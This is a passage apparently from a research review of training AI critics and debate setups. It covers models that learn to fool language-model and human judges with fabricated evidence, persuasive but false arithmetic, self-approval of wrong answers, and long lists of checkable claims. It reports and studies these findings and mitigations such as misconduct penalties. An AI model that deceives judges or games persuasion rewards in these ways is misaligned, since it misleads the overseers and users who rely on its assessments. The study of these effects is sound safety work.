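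Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct number is 5. The first move takes the walker to one of the two points. Each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average. The program was wrong, so the more persuasive criticism led the judge to the right verdict, but its arithmetic was false. A reward based on votes would score this criticism the same as a correct one.

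Arcadia Alignment's result seems to contradict that of Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues report that critics they did not train were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The methods may explain the difference. Best-of-N picks among answers the model would already give, one question at a time. In real training, the answerer can discover a trick that works on every question, and a critic that never changes may have no defence against it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and calls its finding about the critic inconclusive.

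Better rules may not solve the problem if models don't learn the honest strategy the rules are meant to favour. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover–estimator games, the format proposed to counter obfuscated arguments. Despite the theory behind these games, the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

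### Changing the reward or the judge

A developer could reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with fixed answers and an answer key, but the critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for saying whether an answer was right, without involving a judge, it learned reasonably well. The critic could apparently recognise a correct answer more easily than it could persuade the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

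Another option is to penalise false claims. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded more the further it moved a language-model juror towards conviction, with nobody arguing for the defence.

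When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, the prosecutors made about one fabricated claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. Some of these claims were probably not deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the models whether their own fabrications were true, the models answered yes more often as training went on, and more often still when they had to answer as the prosecutor. Spamann found that law students also come to believe in the side they are assigned to argue.

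Prosecutors taught to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at spotting them but used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Penalising misconduct worked better. The researchers listed eleven kinds, such as inventing evidence or making threats, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind a prosecutor used. An honest argument that moves the juror from 10% to 80% then earns 0.7, while one that uses invented evidence to reach 90% earns 0.5.

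With this penalty, the number of kinds of misconduct per case fell by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness grew by only about a quarter during training. The best results came from combining the penalty with examples of honest arguments by a stronger model. False claims were harder to reduce than pressure tactics, perhaps partly because the penalty counts each kind of misconduct once, so a prosecutor who has invented one claim can invent more without increasing the penalty.

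Wei and colleagues could apply the penalty because a second model compared each claim with the list of evidence. A developer could similarly check a critic's quotations against the answer, but that wouldn't reveal bad reasoning about a correctly quoted line of code. Some researchers train a critic to name a specific test that an answer should fail, and reward it only if an outside checker confirms the failure, so sounding convincing doesn't raise its reward.

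In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems and trained it on its own judgements of those answers, without a critic. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problems.

Telling the judge to recalculate the answer hardly helped. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, compared with only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The proposed answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly fresh calculation.

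In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Sah and colleagues, people who gave their own verdict first had much less protection, but they could still change their minds. Zhou's judge accepted an answer only if it matched the one it had committed to. That rule would also protect right answers from a persuasive critic, but only on problems the judge can solve, and people most need a critic for problems they can't solve.

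### Training on people's reactions

The judges in all these training experiments are language models, not people. A person might get tired of reading capital letters and start ignoring the critic, or might believe a technical-sounding bluff that a language model would catch. Carro and colleagues found that debates that helped people did not help weaker language models, so results from one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

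In the best-known study of people, now two years old, Wen and colleagues found that training on imitated human ratings made wrong answers more convincing in all three set-ups. In the two set-ups not described earlier, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for a second question-answering task and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. Thirty-five people judged the answers about long passages, and ten students judged the programs.

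*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the training behind these figures. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages. The model therefore often had no way to find the right answer, and its reward depended on how good its argument sounded.

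When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one set-up and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges or test the other two set-ups. The original study is still evidence that such answers can fool people under time pressure, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human ratings produces them.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. To measure the effect of selecting for real changes in belief, part of the study used a reward model trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

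For openly available models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point agreement scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.6 points, perhaps because each model's replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. The reward model gave higher scores to replies with more claims, and a larger share of those claims was false. A critic trained on people's reactions might therefore learn to produce long lists of specific complaints, even if no single made-up claim helped it persuade anyone. CriticGPT showed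 a similar link between making more claims and making more false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how far people's political opinions moved, but not whether people ended up further from the truth, because there were no established correct answers to compare those opinions with. Their chatbots also argued for a position rather than criticising anyone's work. To find out how much a trained critic misleads people, researchers would need to train one on human judges' verdicts, then have other judges assess both right and wrong answers, with and without its criticism.
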